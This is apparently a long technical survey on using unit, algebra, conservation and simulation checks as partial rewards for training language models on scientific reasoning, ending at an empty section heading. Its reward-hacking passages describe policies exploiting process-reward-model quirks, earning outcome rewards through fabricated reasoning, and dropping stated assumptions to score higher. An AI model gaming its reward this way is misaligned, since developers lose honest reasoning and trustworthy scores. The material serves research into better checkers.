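# Units, symbolic algebra, conservation laws and simulation as partial checks on rewards for scientific reasoning

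## Rewards for reasoning and checks that cover only part of it

Language models owe much of their skill at mathematics and science to reinforcement learning. Developers have a model write solutions to many problems, score each solution automatically, and adjust the model so that it writes more like the ones that scored well. That score is the reward, and what the model learns depends on what the reward measures. In scientific problems, a program can check only some of the work. It can redo the algebra, test whether the units balance or whether energy stays constant, or simulate the system and compare the result with the solution, but it can't determine in general whether the solver was right to ignore air resistance.

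Take a school physics problem. A 0.50 kg block starts at rest 1.2 m up a frictionless ramp (measured vertically). It slides down, crosses a level rough patch 0.80 m long with a friction coefficient of 0.25, and runs into a spring of stiffness 400 N/m. How far does the spring compress? Write h for the height, d for the length of the patch, μ for the friction coefficient, k for the stiffness and x for the compression, and take g = 9.8 m/s². A correct solution might run:

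1. The block loses energy only on the rough patch, and whatever is left goes into the spring.
2. Energy at the start: mgh = 0.50 × 9.8 × 1.2 = 5.88 J.
3. Energy lost to friction: μmgd = 0.25 × 0.50 × 9.8 × 0.80 = 0.98 J.
4. Energy in the spring: ½kx² = mgh − μmgd = 4.90 J.
5. So x = √(2mg(h − μd)/k) = 0.157 m.

Each line is a *step*, one unit of a written solution. Lines 2 to 5 are equations and calculations. Line 1 is a modelling decision, and if it is wrong, the other four lines don't describe the block in the problem.

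### The training loop

The language model being trained is called the *policy*. For each problem, the training program draws a group of solutions from the policy. The solutions differ because the policy picks each word with some randomness. The program scores every solution, then makes the above-average ones more probable and the below-average ones less probable. The company DeepSeek introduced this method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Earlier methods usually needed a second network, about as large as the policy, to estimate the expected reward, while GRPO uses the group's average reward instead.

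If the G solutions in a group earn rewards r₁ to r_G, solution i has the *advantage*

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Suppose the policy writes 16 solutions to the block problem. Four reach 0.157 m and get a reward of 1, and the other twelve get 0. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right solution has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. The update raises the probability of every word in the four right solutions and lowers the probability of every word in the twelve wrong ones. Training limits these changes with a cap on how much any one update counts and a penalty for drifting too far from a reference copy of the model.

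If one of the four got to 0.157 m through a bad step, training reinforces that step along with the rest. If all 16 solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the problem. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of errors in automatic rewards, reports that such groups are common even when the checker makes no mistakes.

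For *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek ran the loop for 10,400 updates on its 671-billion-parameter base model, with 32 questions per update and 16 solutions per question. The model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent.

### Rewards for answers and rewards for steps

Apart from a reward for correct formatting, that training used an *outcome reward*, which depends only on the final answer. It is also an example of *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards* (RLVR), in which a program checks each response and the result is the reward. In mathematics, the program usually extracts the final answer and compares it with a key. In coding, it runs the submitted program against tests. This takes few resources and needs no human judge, but it doesn't check the reasoning that precedes the answer.

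*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) measured how often a 70-billion-parameter model reached right answers to grade-school problems through wrong reasoning. One version learned by reinforcement on final answers alone, and another by imitating human-written solutions. Among solutions with right answers, human raters found at least one wrong step in 19.8 percent of those from the answer-trained version and 11.4 percent of those from the imitating one. Final-answer error rates barely reflected this gap, at 23.5 and 22.3 percent. When a reward model chose among 96 sampled solutions, the shares of right-answer solutions with a wrong step were 12.4 and 4.4 percent. The size of the gap is uncertain because the raters disagreed a good deal and the ranges for the two versions overlap.

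The obvious remedy is to reward the steps. A *process reward model* (PRM) scores each step of a solution, and it needs labelled steps to train on. For *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023), people marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral. The paper's PRM estimates the probability that each step is correct, and a solution's score is the product of those probabilities. Five steps at 0.95 give a score of 0.77, but if one of them falls to 0.2, the score falls to 0.16.

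Lightman and colleagues built their process reward model (PRM) on GPT-4 and used it to pick the best of many sampled solutions. Its pick was right on 78.2 percent of a set of competition problems. On recent exam questions in calculus, chemistry, physics and competition mathematics, the PRM reached 72.9 percent, against 63.8 percent for a reward model trained only on whether final answers were right. But they did not train a policy against the PRM. Picking from a fixed set of solutions is a less demanding test than training, where the policy can learn to write what the PRM scores highly.

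A PRM fits easily into GRPO. *DeepSeekMath* describes a process version in which the training program normalises the step scores across the group, then sets each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores of the steps that end at or after it. This assigns credit and blame to particular parts of a solution instead of spreading them evenly.

A PRM's main weakness is that it predicts whether a step is right instead of checking it. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) makes the same distinction between learned judges of steps and programmatic tests, and *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a policy trained directly on PRM scores can exploit systematic quirks in them. DeepSeek kept learned reward models out of its reasoning training because of this risk. Uesato and colleagues used human labels because they had no reliable program for judging intermediate steps. Checks on units,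 algebra, conservation laws and simulated behaviour are attempts to supply at least part of such a program.

### When the reward is wrong

Programs make mistakes too. A *false accept* is a wrong step or answer that a check passes, and a *false reject* is a correct one that it rejects. For example, a checker that compares text character by character would reject "15.7 cm" for the block problem. False rejects are common in science. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which rule-based answer checkers recognised 86 to 93 percent of correct mathematics answers on average, but only 35 to 58 percent of correct answers to general science questions. They also note that what counts as a false accept depends on what the reward is for. If the reward is meant to reflect valid reasoning, a right answer reached through a bad step is a false accept when the check passes it.

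Some checker errors do limited harm. Let a be the share of wrong solutions that a checker accepts and b the share of correct ones that it rejects. A wrong solution then receives an average reward of a and a correct one receives 1 − b, a difference of 1 − a − b. GRPO subtracts the group average, which leaves only this difference to learn from. One language model that Gupta and Joshi list as a judge of mathematics answers had a = 0.336 and b = 0.162. Correct solutions therefore still receive more reward on average, but the difference is 0.50, half that of a perfect checker.

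That calculation assumes that every wrong solution has the same chance of passing. The assumption fails for checks that test only some properties of a step, because a check that cannot detect a certain kind of mistake passes it every time. A policy that makes that kind of mistake loses no reward for it.

*Reward hacking* occurs when the measured reward rises while the quality it was meant to measure stalls or falls. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition, which is somewhat stricter. The true reward function and the stand-in used for training are *hackable* if they rank at least one pair of policies in opposite order, so that moving from one policy to the other raises the stand-in and lowers the true reward.

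Their example is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner if clean. If the reward counts only the attic and the bedroom, no change that raises the reward can leave the owner worse off. If it counts only the attic, the robot prefers a clean attic (reward 1, true value 1) to a clean bedroom and kitchen (reward 0, true value 2). Roughly, leaving things out of the reward is safe as long as everything left out matters less, combined, than any single thing left in. A reward for physics solutions seems unlikely to meet that condition if it leaves out the choice of model.

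Skalse and colleagues also prove that, across all possible policies, including those that act at random, any two reward functions are hackable unless they rank all policies the same way or one of them is constant. So nearly every imperfect reward is hackable in principle. The theorem does not show that training will find a policy that exploits the flaw, which has to be settled by experiment. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) explain that outcome rewards can be hacked through the reasoning steps, because a valid argument and a fabricated one can earn the same score if both end in the right answer.

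### Complete and partial checks

In mathematics, a check can cover all of the reasoning if the proof is written formally. Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, recalls the definition of proof that David Hilbert gave about a century ago. A proof is a list of formal statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies this statement". A program can therefore check every line of the proof against this rule.

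Lean, a programming language for writing such proofs, does this on a large scale. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) lists formalised theorems including the four-colour theorem and Fermat's Last Theorem, though not every proof on the list used Lean. The work no longer requires a specialist, since *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions that let any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model verify their own papers. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (Xena, 2026), a post on a blog about Lean, reports that about 45 percent of the 722 mathematics papers OpenAI released in October 2026 came with Lean code. OpenAI has since retracted three of the papers over a sign error, and none of those three included Lean code.

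Even this kind of check has limits. Lean has had a bug in its core, and the Xena post advises some tests before anyone trusts Lean code that an AI wrote. The more relevant limit here is that Lean certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement captures the intended problem, as Gupta and Joshi note. Comparing the statement with the intended problem is usually a small job next to checking the proof of a long theorem, but for the block on the ramp, getting from the words to the equations is most of the physics.

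A *partial check* is a program that tests a condition every correct step of some kind must meet, but which wrong steps may also meet. Failing the check is strong evidence of an error, provided the program read the step correctly, but passing is much weaker evidence that the step is correct. *Coverage* is the share of a solution's steps that at least one check applies to. In the solution above, coverage is four out of five, because a program can check the units or arithmetic in lines 2 to 5 but no check applies to line 1.

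High coverage can make a solution look better than it is, though. Zi, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-symbolic PRM*, describe steps that run without error and have consistent units but are still wrong, such as one that uses an object's initial velocity instead of its final velocity. They say such steps lack *groundedness*, meaning that they do not apply the right principle to the right quantities of the problem.

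### Five ways to get the block wrong

| Version | Mistake | Formula for x | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | The square root is missing | 2mg(h − μd)/k | 0.0245, written as metres |
| (b) | The friction term has the wrong sign | √(2mg(h + μd)/k) | 0.185 m |
| (c) | The factor 2 is missing | √(mg(h − μd)/k) | 0.111 m |
| (d) | h stands in for d in the friction term | √(2mg(h − μh)/k) | 0.148 m |
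| (e) | The solver assumes no friction under the spring, although the problem says there is some | √(2mg(h − μd)/k) | 0.157 m |

Version (e) belongs to a slightly different problem, in which the floor under the spring is rough as well. If the friction coefficient there is also 0.25, the right answer is 0.153 m. The solver ignored a sentence of the problem but is off by only 2 percent, so an answer checker with a 5 percent tolerance would give the answer full marks.

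Checks based on units, symbolic algebra, conservation laws and simulation catch different errors. How much of a scientific solution can these checks cover together, and in which fields? When a policy trains on a reward that covers only that part, does the rest of its reasoning improve, stay the same or get worse?

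## Turning written reasoning into claims a program can check

The policy writes prose, but a checking program needs something it can run, such as an equation or a number with a unit, so software has to translate the prose first. The check will fail a correct step if the software misreads it, and will pass a wrong step if the software corrects it during translation.

### From a sentence to a verdict

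Line 3 of the block solution is "Energy lost to friction: μmgd = 0.25 × 0.50 × 9.8 × 0.80 = 0.98 J." To check this line, a program has to split the solution into steps, extract the quantities, identify which earlier steps this one relies on, choose a check and return a result.

Splitting a solution into its numbered steps doesn't always separate its claims. Line 3 contains two: that μmgd equals the product of those four numbers, and that the product is 0.98 J. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that checks students' written proofs by cutting each sentence into the smallest statements that stand on their own and labeling each one a declaration or an assertion. Declarations always pass, because students may introduce whatever assumptions they like. That rule suits a mathematics course, but here it would pass line 1 of the block solution, which is an assumption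 and the line most worth doubting.

The program needs a list of the quantities given in the problem (such as m = 0.50 kg, h = 1.2 m, and μ = 0.25 with no unit) and those computed in earlier lines.

Recording which earlier steps each step uses lets a checker separate a mistake from the correct reasoning that follows it. Suppose the solver slips in line 3 and writes 1.98 J, then carries on correctly to 3.90 J in line 4 and 0.140 m in line 5. A checker that recomputes every line from the problem's own numbers fails lines 3, 4 and 5, so a reward based on it would penalize two lines of sound reasoning. A checker that tests each line against the earlier lines it uses, such as lines 2 and 3 for line 4, fails only line 3. *Premise-Augmented Reasoning Chains Improve Error Identification in Math reasoning with LLMs* (2025) describes this second approach. A language model finds the premises of each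 step, meaning the earlier steps that are necessary and sufficient for it, and then judges the step under those premises alone.

The product in line 3 needs an arithmetic check, and the joule needs a units check. No check applies to line 1, so its result should be "not applicable".

### Parsing afterwards, or writing for the checker

The least intrusive approach is to let the policy write freely and parse the text afterwards, usually with a second language model. For instance, the tool in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) takes the steps that a program could verify and uses GPT-5 to identify which earlier steps each one depends on.

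A parser can only find what the solution states. *SciIF* (Su, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models, all from 2025 or earlier, on university-level science problems with explicit instructions to state things like their unit conventions or the range over which a formula holds. The best scores were 45.8 percent for unit conventions and 32.7 percent for the range. The judges were strict and did not fill in anything a model left implicit, but a program that parses free text has much the same limitation.

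The alternative is to make the policy write for the checker. Zi and colleagues have a 7-billion-parameter policy write each step as a record with three parts: an operation, pointers to the quantities it uses, and the outputs with their values and units. The operation comes from a fixed list of 128 calculations and 15 logical moves, such as substituting one equation into another. Line 3 might become two records:

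- *calc_friction*, applied to μ, m and g, gives a friction force of 1.225 N.
- *calc_work*, applied to that force and d, gives an energy loss of 0.98 J.

The checker confirms that the pointers lead to quantities of the right type, runs the operation itself, and compares the resulting value and unit with what the policy wrote. The operation's name specifies which calculation to run, so the checker doesn't need to interpret anything.

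Only the problem statement still needs a parser. An 8-billion-parameter model reads it and lists the given quantities, and it captured the full initial state in 95.2 percent of cases. In the other 4.8 percent, the checker tests the policy's steps against a list that was incomplete or wrong from the start.

The checker also rejects ordinary rounding. It allows a relative error of one part in 100,000, so "0.157 m" fails when the unrounded value is 0.156525 m, a difference of 0.3 percent, although most physics teachers would accept three significant figures. Zi and colleagues acknowledge that a rigid format can also hurt the policy's reasoning on hard problems. If the policy keeps failing to produce valid records, their system lets it solve the problem in free text and then has a model translate that text into records, which brings back the parser that the schema was meant to avoid.

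### Checks while the policy is writing

A policy can also write its calculations as code, usually in Python, and have them run as it reasons. But code that runs without an error can still compute the wrong thing. On 100 competition mathematics problems that needed more than four steps, Zi and colleagues found that Python ran flawed logic without raising an error 21 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for their schema. Their system also used a trained process reward model to choose between steps, so the schema probably doesn't account for the whole gap.

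Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) use neither the schema nor the second model in *Catch It Where It Happens*. While the policy writes, a program uses pattern matching to find finished equations, splits chains like a = b = c into pairs, and evaluates both sides of each pair, substituting sample values for any symbols. If the sides differ, the program stops the policy, discards whatever came after the faulty line, adds a short remark that the line is wrong, with the two mismatched values, and lets the policy continue. The program interrupts at most three times per question, and each check takes 22 to 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

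They tested this on 2,700 symbolic mathematics problems without training the models at all:

| Model size | Accuracy without checks | Accuracy with checks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 billion | 62.4% | 68.0% |
| 12 billion | 45.2% | 48.2% |
| 4 billion | 23.4% | 24.8% |

Answers became 6 to 7 percent longer. Almost all of the improvement came from answers in which the program found a violation, where accuracy rose by 6 to 10 points. The method is limited by how often this happens, since the program could detect a violation in only 22 to 72 percent of wrong answers, depending on the model.

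A model can write its own checks instead, but it can then get both the answer and the check wrong. In *Think Again or Think Longer?* (Dip, Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a 4-billion-parameter model answered 500 competition problems and then tested its answers, for example by checking units and bounds or substituting the answer back in. Accuracy rose from 59.0 to 75.5 percent, largely because many first attempts had reached the length limit, but 2.2 percent of answers went from right to wrong. Allowing a longer first attempt, without the checks, raised accuracy to 76.0 percent.

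### Computing coverage

The block solution's coverage of 4/5 (80 percent) assumes that the checker has the list of given quantities. It also depends on how the program splits the text into claims. Line 1 makes two modelling claims, that only the rough patch removes energy and that the spring gets the rest. Counting them separately lowers coverage to 4/6 (67 percent).

Coverage depends even more on the extractor. The program that Elimelech and colleagues use skips equations with a single symbol on one side, since these are usually definitions, and equations whose two sides contain different symbols, since these are usually conditions to solve. Both filters make sense for symbolic algebra, where a derivation mostly rewrites one expression as another. In the block solution, they leave only the numerical products in lines 2 and 3, assuming the program can remove the joule units, so coverage falls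 to 2/5. None of the five wrong versions discussed earlier would trigger an interruption.

Zi and colleagues report that the operations in their schema cover 94.2 percent of the steps in reference solutions. The uncovered steps differ systematically from the rest. The example they give is an explanation of why friction is negligible, which is the same kind of decision as line 1. Coverage also varies a lot by subject, with the checker abstaining on 4.2 percent of operations in algebra and calculus problems, 26.1 percent in the 2024 AIME and 38.5 percent in geometry.

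### Why "not applicable" needs its own result

Each step can pass, fail or be impossible to check, but a program that turns these results into a single reward may reduce them to two. If the reward is the share of steps that pass, it depends on how the program treats steps it cannot check. The table gives that share for four versions of the block solution under different treatments of those steps.

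| Solution | Counted as fail | Counted as pass | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| As written | 4/5 | 5/5 | 4/4 |
| Line 1 deleted | 4/4 | 4/4 | 4/4 |
| Arithmetic slip in line 3 | 3/5 | 4/5 | 3/4 |
| Line 3 replaced by "friction takes some of the energy" | 3/5 | 5/5 | 3/3 |

Counting "not applicable" as a failure penalizes a vague sentence as much as a wrong calculation, and the policy can earn more reward by deleting its one statement of assumptions. Counting it as a pass gives vague sentences full marks. Excluding the step from the score is the most honest option, but it doesn't discourage vagueness, so a pass rate means little without the share of steps that were checked.

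The systems described above distinguish steps that fail a check from steps that could not be checked. The checker in *Catch It Where It Happens* returns "holds", "fails", "not evaluable" or "timeout", and interrupts the policy only for "fails". Zi and colleagues discard steps that fail but send steps marked "Unverified" to their PRM, which has to judge both the calculation and the choice of principle.

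### How often answer checkers reject correct answers

The best measurements of false rejects come from final answers, which are the easiest part of a solution to extract. Most of the figures below come from two studies that Gupta and Joshi survey. The rates quoted earlier for mathematics and general science come from the first study.

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, tested three widely used rule-based checkers on answers from a 32-billion-parameter model. GPT-4o labelled the answers as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed closely with those of human judges on a sample of 1,000. The table shows each checker's recall, the share of correct answers it accepts. The false-reject rate is 1 minus recall.

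| Checker | Mathematics, average of four datasets | Hardest of the four | General science |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-Math | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.58 |
| Hugging Face | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.47 |

The general science set also includes subjects such as finance. At least 98 percent of the answers the checkers accepted were right. Recall fell as the models writing the answers got stronger, partly because only strong models solve the problems whose answers take complicated forms.

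Many of the rejected answers differ from the answer key only in form. One checker rejected 45° where the key had π/4. *Scaling Physical Reasoning with the PHYSICS Dataset* (2025) lists 600 nm against 0.6 × 10⁻⁶ m as a typical failure, along with a formula written with ln 3 in the key and a rounded decimal in the answer.

Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, isolated the effect of form by rewriting 4,990 reference answers without changing their meaning. Four checker configurations accepted between 53.8 and 95.2 percent of these rewrites. The same library accepted 53.8 percent in one setting and 79.9 percent in another. In the latter setting, whitespace and punctuation caused 93.0 percent of the failures, and adding a full stop after a fraction was enough to make the checker reject an answer it had accepted. These results show that reported accuracy depends heavily on settings that papers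 rarely mention, although the acceptance rates in training would differ because real answers don't contain every kind of rewrite equally often.

Xin also separates rejections from cases where the checker returned no verdict. One configuration, built on the algebra library SymPy, reached a verdict on only 87.3 percent of the rewrites, but all of those verdicts were correct. Another reached a verdict on every rewrite and wrongly rejected 4.8 percent. If crashes count as rejections, the SymPy checker seems to wrongly reject more answers than the other, even though its problem is parsing. When the answers are wrong, counting crashes as rejections makes a checker look better than it is, since one that crashed on every input would have a false-accept rate of zero.

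The SymPy checker tolerated a relative error of one part in 10,000, so it wrongly accepted any answer that was off by one when the correct answer was 10,000 or larger, such as 10,001 for 10,000.

The survey by Gupta and Joshi reports two more figures, which have different denominators. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, a rule-based checker rejected 10.4 percent of correct answers. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5 percent were correct. The second figure is a share of rejections rather than of correct answers, so the false-reject rate could be much lower.

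A common fix, used in the PHYSICS evaluation, is to treat a rule-based rejection as inconclusive and have a language model judge the answer. Huang and colleagues found that this raised recall by about 3 points in mathematics while precision stayed above 98 percent, although a policy in training can learn to fool some of these models. In *SCI-Verifier*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2025) built a deliberately difficult test of answer equivalence in five areas, and every model they compared did worst in physics. GPT-5 judged 74.6 percent of the physics cases correctly, against 89.0 percent in biology.

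### When the extracted claim is not what the solution said

A person can catch a false reject by reading the rejected answer and seeing that it was right. Extraction can also cause false accepts, which are harder to notice, when the translator turns a wrong step into a correct claim and the checker passes it.

*Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) gives an example using the true statement that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1. The written proof wrongly factors the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). An AI system asked to translate this proof into Lean produced a different, valid proof. Lean accepted the new proof, but the written argument was never checked.

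*FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) describes three errors in translating written reasoning into formal statements. In *silent correction*, an invalid step becomes a true statement. In *error induction*, a valid step becomes a false one. In *semantic drift*, the translation changes a step's meaning but not whether it is true. To measure the first two, Cornish and colleagues took steps from mathematical solutions, made altered versions that should no longer hold, translated both versions into Lean, and had a program try to prove or disprove each one.

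In one altered step, x was a real number satisfying 3ˣ = 5, but the translator declared it a natural number. No natural number satisfies that equation, and anything follows from an impossible premise, so the false conclusion became provable.

All four specialised translators tested often corrected errors silently, and those that handled valid steps best did so most often. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, did so significantly less. The method gives only a lower bound on unfaithful translation, because it cannot detect semantic drift and the proving program sometimes fails to settle a statement.

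Guo and colleagues point out that translators are usually built to produce Lean code that compiles for a given theorem, but if a system silently repairs a flawed argument, students can't tell whether it understood and verified their own reasoning. The same could easily happen in physics. If a solver writes mgh + μmgd, a translator trained on thousands of energy problems may well change the plus sign to the correct minus sign.

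*Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) proposes a test that needs no reference translation. A model translates the text into a formal statement, translates that statement back into prose, and then translates the prose into a second formal statement. If the two formal statements are not equivalent, some stage changed the meaning, and the system tries to repair that stage. This should catch unstable translations. It seems less likely to catch silent correction, because if the first translation fixes a mistake in the text, the later stages start from the corrected statement and the two formal statements can still match. LeanSide shows students its interpretation of each step in plain language so that they can object, but nobody reads each step during reinforcement learning.

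A model that translates free text into records can correct the policy's mistakes on the way. Extractors that copy equations literally avoid this problem because pattern matching doesn't use any expectation of what the policy should have written, but they make cruder mistakes. For example, √(a²b) = a√b holds if a is a length and therefore positive, but a program without that context may try a negative value for a and reject the step. A schema also avoids translation, as long as the policy writes the records itself.

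## Checking units and dimensions

Both sides of a physics equation must be the same kind of quantity. A formula that equates a length with a time or an area is wrong whatever numbers go into it. A *dimension* is a kind of quantity, such as length, and a *unit* is a standard amount of it, such as the metre or the foot.

### The algorithm

The checker assigns every quantity a vector of exponents, one for each base dimension. The International System of Units has seven base dimensions, but the block problem involves only mass, length and time.

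| Quantity | Unit | Mass | Length | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | kg | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| g | m/s² | 0 | 1 | −2 |
| h, d, x | m | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| μ | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| k | N/m, or kg/s² | 1 | 0 | −2 |

Four rules then cover most formulas:

- Multiplying two quantities adds their vectors, and dividing subtracts them.
- Raising a quantity to a power multiplies its vector by that power, so a square root halves it.
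- Two quantities can be added, subtracted or equated only if their vectors are identical.
- The argument of exp, log, sin or cos must be dimensionless, meaning that its vector is all zeros. Otherwise exp(t) = 1 + t + t²/2 + … would add a time to a time squared.

The program works through a formula from the inside out. In x = √(2mg(h − μd)/k), the term μd is a length, so subtracting it from h is allowed. Multiplying by mg gives (1, 2, −2), the vector for energy. Dividing by k gives (0, 2, 0), and the square root halves that to (0, 1, 0), which matches x.

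Version (a) of the solution lacks the square root, so its right side is in square metres and the check rejects it. The program needs the formula to catch this, because "x = 0.0245 m" on its own has the correct units. Versions (b), (c), (d) and (e) pass.

A unit checker has to allow fractional exponents. A solver may correctly split √(2gh) into √(2g) × √h, and √h has a length exponent of ½. *A Calculus for Units of Measure with Conversion* (Allen, 2026) uses rational exponents throughout.

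Allen proves that if a program obeys the rules and neither converts units nor names a particular one, it cannot depend on how big a metre is. When the block problem is restated in centimetres, h = 120, d = 80 and g = 980, and any length should become 100 times larger as a number. The correct formula gives 15.7, the same length as before. Version (a) gives 245, which is 10,000 times its earlier result. Version (c) goes from 0.111 to 11.1, as a length should, although it is wrong in both systems.

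### Which mistakes pass

Six symbols each appear once on the right side of the formula. There are 30 ways to replace one of them with another, and the check catches 28. It misses replacing h with d, which gives 0.121 m, and replacing d with h, which is version (d).

A check that catches 93 percent of random symbol substitutions will catch a smaller share of solvers' actual mix-ups. A solver who confuses two quantities will usually confuse two of the same kind, such as two distances or an initial and a final velocity, and those substitutions pass. The rate also drops when a problem has many quantities of the same kind. Newton's law of gravitation, written with coordinates for both bodies, has nine symbols (G, two masses and six coordinates). Counting substitutions the same way gives 72, of which the check catches only 40.

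The *Buckingham pi theorem*, published in 1914, gives the exact limit. It states that a dimensionally consistent equation among n quantities can be rewritten as an equation among n − r dimensionless products of them, where r is the number of independent base dimensions involved. The block problem has seven quantities and three base dimensions, which leaves four products: x/h, d/h, μ and kh/(mg). Every formula for x that passes the check therefore has the form

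x = h · G(d/h, μ, kh/(mg)),

where G can be any function whatsoever. In the correct formula, G is √(2(1 − μd/h) · mg/(kh)). Version (b) changes the minus sign inside G to a plus, version (c) drops the 2, and version (d) replaces d/h with 1. Version (e) uses a G that belongs to a different problem. Even x = 1000h passes. No refinement of the algorithm would help here, since numerical factors, signs and functions of dimensionless products look the same in every system of units.

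The check is much stronger when few dimensionless products exist. Allen's example is the period of a pendulum, which might depend on the bob's mass, the arm's length ℓ, gravity g and the release angle θ. The only dimensionless product of those four is θ, so the period must be √(ℓ/g) · G(θ). No other quantity has mass in its dimensions, so nothing could cancel the bob's mass, and the check rejects every formula in which the period depends on it. Only G, which approaches 2π for small swings, has to be derived from mechanics.

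### Units as well as dimensions

A check that compares only exponent vectors would accept "3 m + 2 ft = 5 m", because all three terms are lengths. Investigators traced the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter to an error of this type, in ground software that reported thruster impulse in pound-seconds where the specification called for newton-seconds. Both units are a force multiplied by a time, so their exponent vectors are identical.

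A units library stores a unit with every number. Pint, a library for Python, converts feet to metres before adding them and raises an error if code tries to add metres to seconds. Allen's system rejects even metres plus feet until the programmer writes the conversion.

Answer checkers already use such libraries. CAMEL-AI's *Source code for camel.verifiers.physics_verifier*, part of an open-source toolkit for language-model agents, checks only the final answer. It uses the algebra library SymPy to convert the answer to the answer key's unit, then compares the numbers. The default tolerance is 1 percent, but it widens to as much as 10 percent when the key has few digits. If the key for version (e)'s problem is 0.153 m, the program rejects 0.157 m. If the key is 0.15 m, the tolerance becomes 7 percent and the wrong answer passes. The program also treats a unit it cannot parse as a mismatch,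 which merges "fail" with "not applicable" and can reject correct answers.

### Awkward cases

Torque and energy have the same vector, (1, 2, −2), so an equation that sets one equal to the other passes the check. *AI Feynman* (Udrescu and Tegmark, 2019) also lists them with identical units in its table for a program that searches for physical formulas. Pressure, energy density and Young's modulus share a vector in that table as well. Making angle a base dimension and measuring torque in joules per radian would separate torque from energy, but the correct formula for arc length, s = rθ, would then fail because its right side would be a length times an angle.

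Dimensional checks can miss errors with angles because angles are normally dimensionless. A solver who types sin(30) into a program that expects radians gets −0.99 instead of 0.5, and comparing dimension vectors does not reveal the mistake. The check also misses confusion between frequency and angular frequency, because both are "per second" and differ only by a factor of 2π.

Converting Celsius to kelvin requires adding 273.15 rather than multiplying by a factor. A solver who overlooks this might conclude that heating a sealed gas from 20 °C to 40 °C doubles its pressure. Dividing one temperature by the other is dimensionally valid, but the pressure rises by only about 7 percent. By default, Pint does not allow Celsius temperatures to be multiplied, and it has a separate unit for temperature differences. These safeguards only help if the extracted quantity still carries its Celsius label.

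In *natural units*, physicists set constants such as the speed of light to 1 and drop them from their equations. E² = p² + m² is then correct, but a checker that uses the standard dimension vectors rejects it. If the checker treats length and time as the same dimension, it accepts this equation but also many wrong ones. *lean units* (ecyrbe, 2025), a units library for the Lean language, keeps natural units as a separate system, so a person or program has to determine which system a solution uses.

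Ordinary shorthand causes false rejects too. Many physics teachers would accept s = 4.9t² for a falling object, although it omits the unit of 4.9, which is m/s². Integrating dV/V gives ln V₂ − ln V₁. Each logarithm has a volume as its argument, which breaks the fourth rule, but together they make ln(V₂/V₁), whose argument is dimensionless. A checker that doesn't combine the logarithms first will reject a correct line.

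### Dimensions in Lean

The rules in a units library are only as reliable as the library's code. *Formalizing Dimensional Analysis Using the Lean Theorem Prover* (Bobbin, Jones and colleagues, 2025) defines dimensions in Lean, so that Lean can check proofs about them. In this formalization, a dimension is a function that takes a base dimension and returns an exponent. The function for velocity, for example, returns 1 for length, −1 for time and 0 for mass. The user chooses the base dimensions, which can include currency. A physical variable is a value paired with a dimension.

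From these definitions they prove that dimensions form an Abelian group under multiplication. This means that the order and grouping of factors don't matter, multiplying by the dimensionless element changes nothing, and every dimension has an inverse. They also prove facts about particular formulas. The main example is the Lennard-Jones potential, which describes the energy between two molecules at distance r as 4ε((σ/r)¹² − (σ/r)⁶). They prove that the energy is zero when r = σ, and they derive its rate of change with distance, which gives the force.

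A Lean theorem can establish more than a units library such as Pint. The theorem covers every value that meets its assumptions, whereas Pint tests a calculation each time it runs, with the numbers supplied. The theorem can also cover both value and dimension, so a proof can show that a formula gives the right number and the right kind of quantity.

In one respect, though, the formalisation is more permissive than a library. Addition in Lean must return a result for every pair of dimensions, so Bobbin and colleagues define it to return the shared dimension when the two match, and leave the result unspecified when they differ, as with a length plus a time. Lean accepts such an expression, and the problem appears only when someone tries to prove something about it. In a draft of the paper, Bobbin and colleagues note that a user can pass a temperature to the Lennard-Jones formula in place of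 the distance r, and will get an error only when a proof needs the result to be an energy. Other designs catch such mistakes sooner. In a Lean forum exchange with Wieser (2025), Moreira-Rosa demonstrates a library whose type checker rejects dimensionally wrong statements as soon as the user writes them.

The draft gives the pi theorem as two definitions, one for the number of dimensionless products and one for the products themselves. Allen goes further and proves the theorem in Lean, including for programs that convert between units. For example, a program that computes a period from a mass alone must return zero if it respects changes of unit. These proofs apply to a policy's solution only after the solution has been translated into Lean, which carries the risks described earlier.

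### Unit checkers for scientific code

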